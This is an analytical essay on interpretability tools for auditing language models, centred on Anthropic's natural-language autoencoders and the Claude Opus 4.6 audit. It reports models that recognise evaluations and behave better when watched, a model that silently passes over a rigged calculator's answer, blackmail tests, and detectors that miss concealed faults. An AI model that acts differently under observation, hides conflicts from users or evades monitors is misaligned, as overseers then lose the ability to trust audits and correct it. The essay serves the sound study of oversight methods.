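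The team's main evidence comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders during much of 2024. Each new design had lower reconstruction error than the last at the same sparsity, but the researchers didn't know how low the error needed to be, or what a tool with a given error could do. They learned more from testing the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. Autoencoders did prove useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but the team cut back its work on them because they didn't seem useful enough to justify the effort.

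The same post describes a success. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. This concrete result affected an audit, but the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

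A basic researcher could object that they don't need a usefulness threshold. To choose the better of two ways of training a tool, they only need a measure that reliably rises as the tool improves. Early versions of a good idea may be useless for every job, and a threshold would lead people to abandon them. One commenter on the DeepMind post makes a related argument, that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world.

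The DeepMind researchers accept part of this. They say undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some researchers should do it, but they think too many people already prefer it. They suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a task that the findings help with. The task can be as simple as predicting what an experiment will show. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic has audited several Claude models, finds tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research.

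The objection seems right about what a researcher needs from day to day, but a signal of improvement must still measure the right thing. Reconstruction error gave the DeepMind team an excellent signal but little information about what autoencoders could do. An occasional task test can show whether a better score still means progress toward the goal. Until then, the researcher can claim only that the tool is better than the last one by that measure.

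Tasks can mislead too. The DeepMind post describes a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now", which could score very well on a benchmark and still fail against real deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that measures of success at changing a model's behaviour will crowd out understanding, and that natural-language autoencoders fail on both counts. The second claim is too strong, given that the tool improved performance in Anthropic's auditing game. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation.

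### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Because this was real work on a new model, the audit is best read as a case report. It can show that a tool helped, but not how often it would help.

In the first case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the language the model would use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated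 answer, and they later found such examples.

This is good corroboration, because the training data exist independently of the tool. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem. The case also has no control group, so it doesn't measure uplift. An engineer who saw Russian answers to English questions might have searched the training data for mismatched languages without the tool.

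In the second case, researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. Attribution graphs, a separate method, also showed that the model drew more strongly on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. The graphs support their account of the arithmetic but don't settle whether the model planned to deceive.

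Third, the model seemed to suspect it was being tested more often than it said so. For each transcript, the researchers took explanations at 50 random points and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them referred to a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed the conditions instead. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, while strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested raised it.

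These checks support comparisons between conditions, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure. The percentages themselves depend on arbitrary choices. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, independently of the others, the share of transcripts that the researchers counted as aware by mistake would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 5\%$$

and checking more points would raise it. The researchers estimated the noise from 50 coding sessions, 2 of which came out as aware. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% on a particular test wouldn't mean much.

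The audit can't provide a miss rate because nobody has a complete list of Opus 4.6's hidden problems, but it does show that the tool misses some things. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the tool flagged for signs of awareness. The rate of false leads is also unknown, since the published cases are ones the researchers could corroborate.

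### How much training guarantees about an explanation

The explanations often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring points. They therefore read explanations for repeated themes. These findings are based on claims about the input text, which anyone can check, and may not hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

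A later experiment raises a more basic doubt. Before its main training, the autoencoder learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a text. Researchers repeated the procedure on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but asked Claude for false guesses. After the main training, the reconstructed activations captured 68% of the variation in the originals, almost as much as the 70% for a normally trained tool. Yet an AI judge rated only 0.7% of the explanations' claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal tool. The normal tool's rate had also fallen during training, from 21%.

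So a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true explanation. This is probably partly because the explanations usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to recover much of the activation. Training did remove some irrelevant material, since nearly all mentions of ancient Carthage soon disappeared when Claude's guesses expressed a love of it. The Opus 4.6 tool is also much more accurate than these small ones. About 64% of its claims about themes were judged plausible, but only about a quarter of its claims about details were. The experiment is a strong reason to corroborate such a tool's explanations, as Anthropic tries to do, but it doesn't overturn findings that already have independent support.

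### What developers' documents reveal about release decisions

Anthropic's recent safety documents treat the alignment audit as one part of a larger argument. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability is not a separate ground. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

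A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low" because of greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the audit of the newer Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript and a judge scored the evidence that awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. The evidence was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Although the tools can detect this problem with the audit, a reader without such an estimate can't tell what the audit would have found otherwise, or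 how far to discount the model's good results.

### A better tool that misses 40% of faults

Suppose a company screens 10,000 customised versions of its model, and 2% of them have a serious fault. Its old tool catches 40% of the faults and raises a false alarm for 12% of the sound models. A new tool catches 60%, with false alarms for 10%. If p is the share of models with a fault, s the share of faults that the tool catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

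$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught, out of 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Faults missed | 120 | 80 |
| False alarms, out of 9,800 sound models | 1,176 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Share of models without an alarm that have a fault | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The new tool is better on every row. But about 89% of its alarms are false, and it misses 40% of the faults.

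A benchmark could easily hide this. If the company had tested the new tool on a set of models where half had a planted fault, 86% of its alarms would have been true. The tool would be the same, but faults would be 25 times as common as in practice.

### Leads and reassurance

Whether the new tool is good enough depends on what the company does with its output. If engineers use alarms as leads and can check each one in an hour, they will find about one fault per 9 hours of checking. Finding a fault would take about 16 hours with the old tool and 50 hours if they chose models at random. False alarms waste time, but the engineers discover that they are false when they check them. Anthropic used its explanations in this way when it searched for the mismatched training examples.

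The company might instead release every model for which the tool raises no alarm. The chance of a fault in such a model is 0.9%, down from 2%, which is only slightly reassuring. If the company can accept a fault in only 1 of every 1,000 models it releases, the tool would have to catch about 96% of faults at the same false-alarm rate. The absence of an alarm also becomes weaker evidence if developers keep adjusting a model until the alarms stop, since they may have removed the warning without fixing the fault.

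A second tool helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Two tools that each miss 40% of faults would together miss 16% if their misses were independent. If both read the same activations and a fault doesn't show up in them, both tools will miss it.

### What comparisons leave out

A tool that catches 60% of faults on average may still miss every fault of a particular type. If 80% of faults are ordinary mistakes and the tool catches three quarters of them, it reaches 60% without catching any deliberate concealment. For a release decision, the company should look at the tool's worst result on any serious type of fault, including faults in models trained to hide them.

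Results may not carry over to the next model either. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's test, which switches off weak neurons, on 23 open models. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token. Larger models therefore look simpler by share but more complicated by number, and an engineer who has to read the neurons may care more about the number. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, also wants tests on unfamiliar inputs, such as nonsense text and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The suggested standard is that an explanation should be more informative than reading the prompt, which none of the tools in CHIVE achieved.

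The compute a tool needs limits how much of a model's behaviour anyone can examine with it. A natural-language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts, which are common in audits of real use, impractical to cover in full. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the main training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A tool that needs less compute might find more faults overall, even with a lower catch rate, because a team can use it on more transcripts.

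The user's skill and resources also matter. The people who traced the Russian answers had helped build the tool, knew which of its statements to distrust, and could search the model's training data. An outside auditor with the same explanations and no access to the data could have suspected the mismatched examples but could not have found them.
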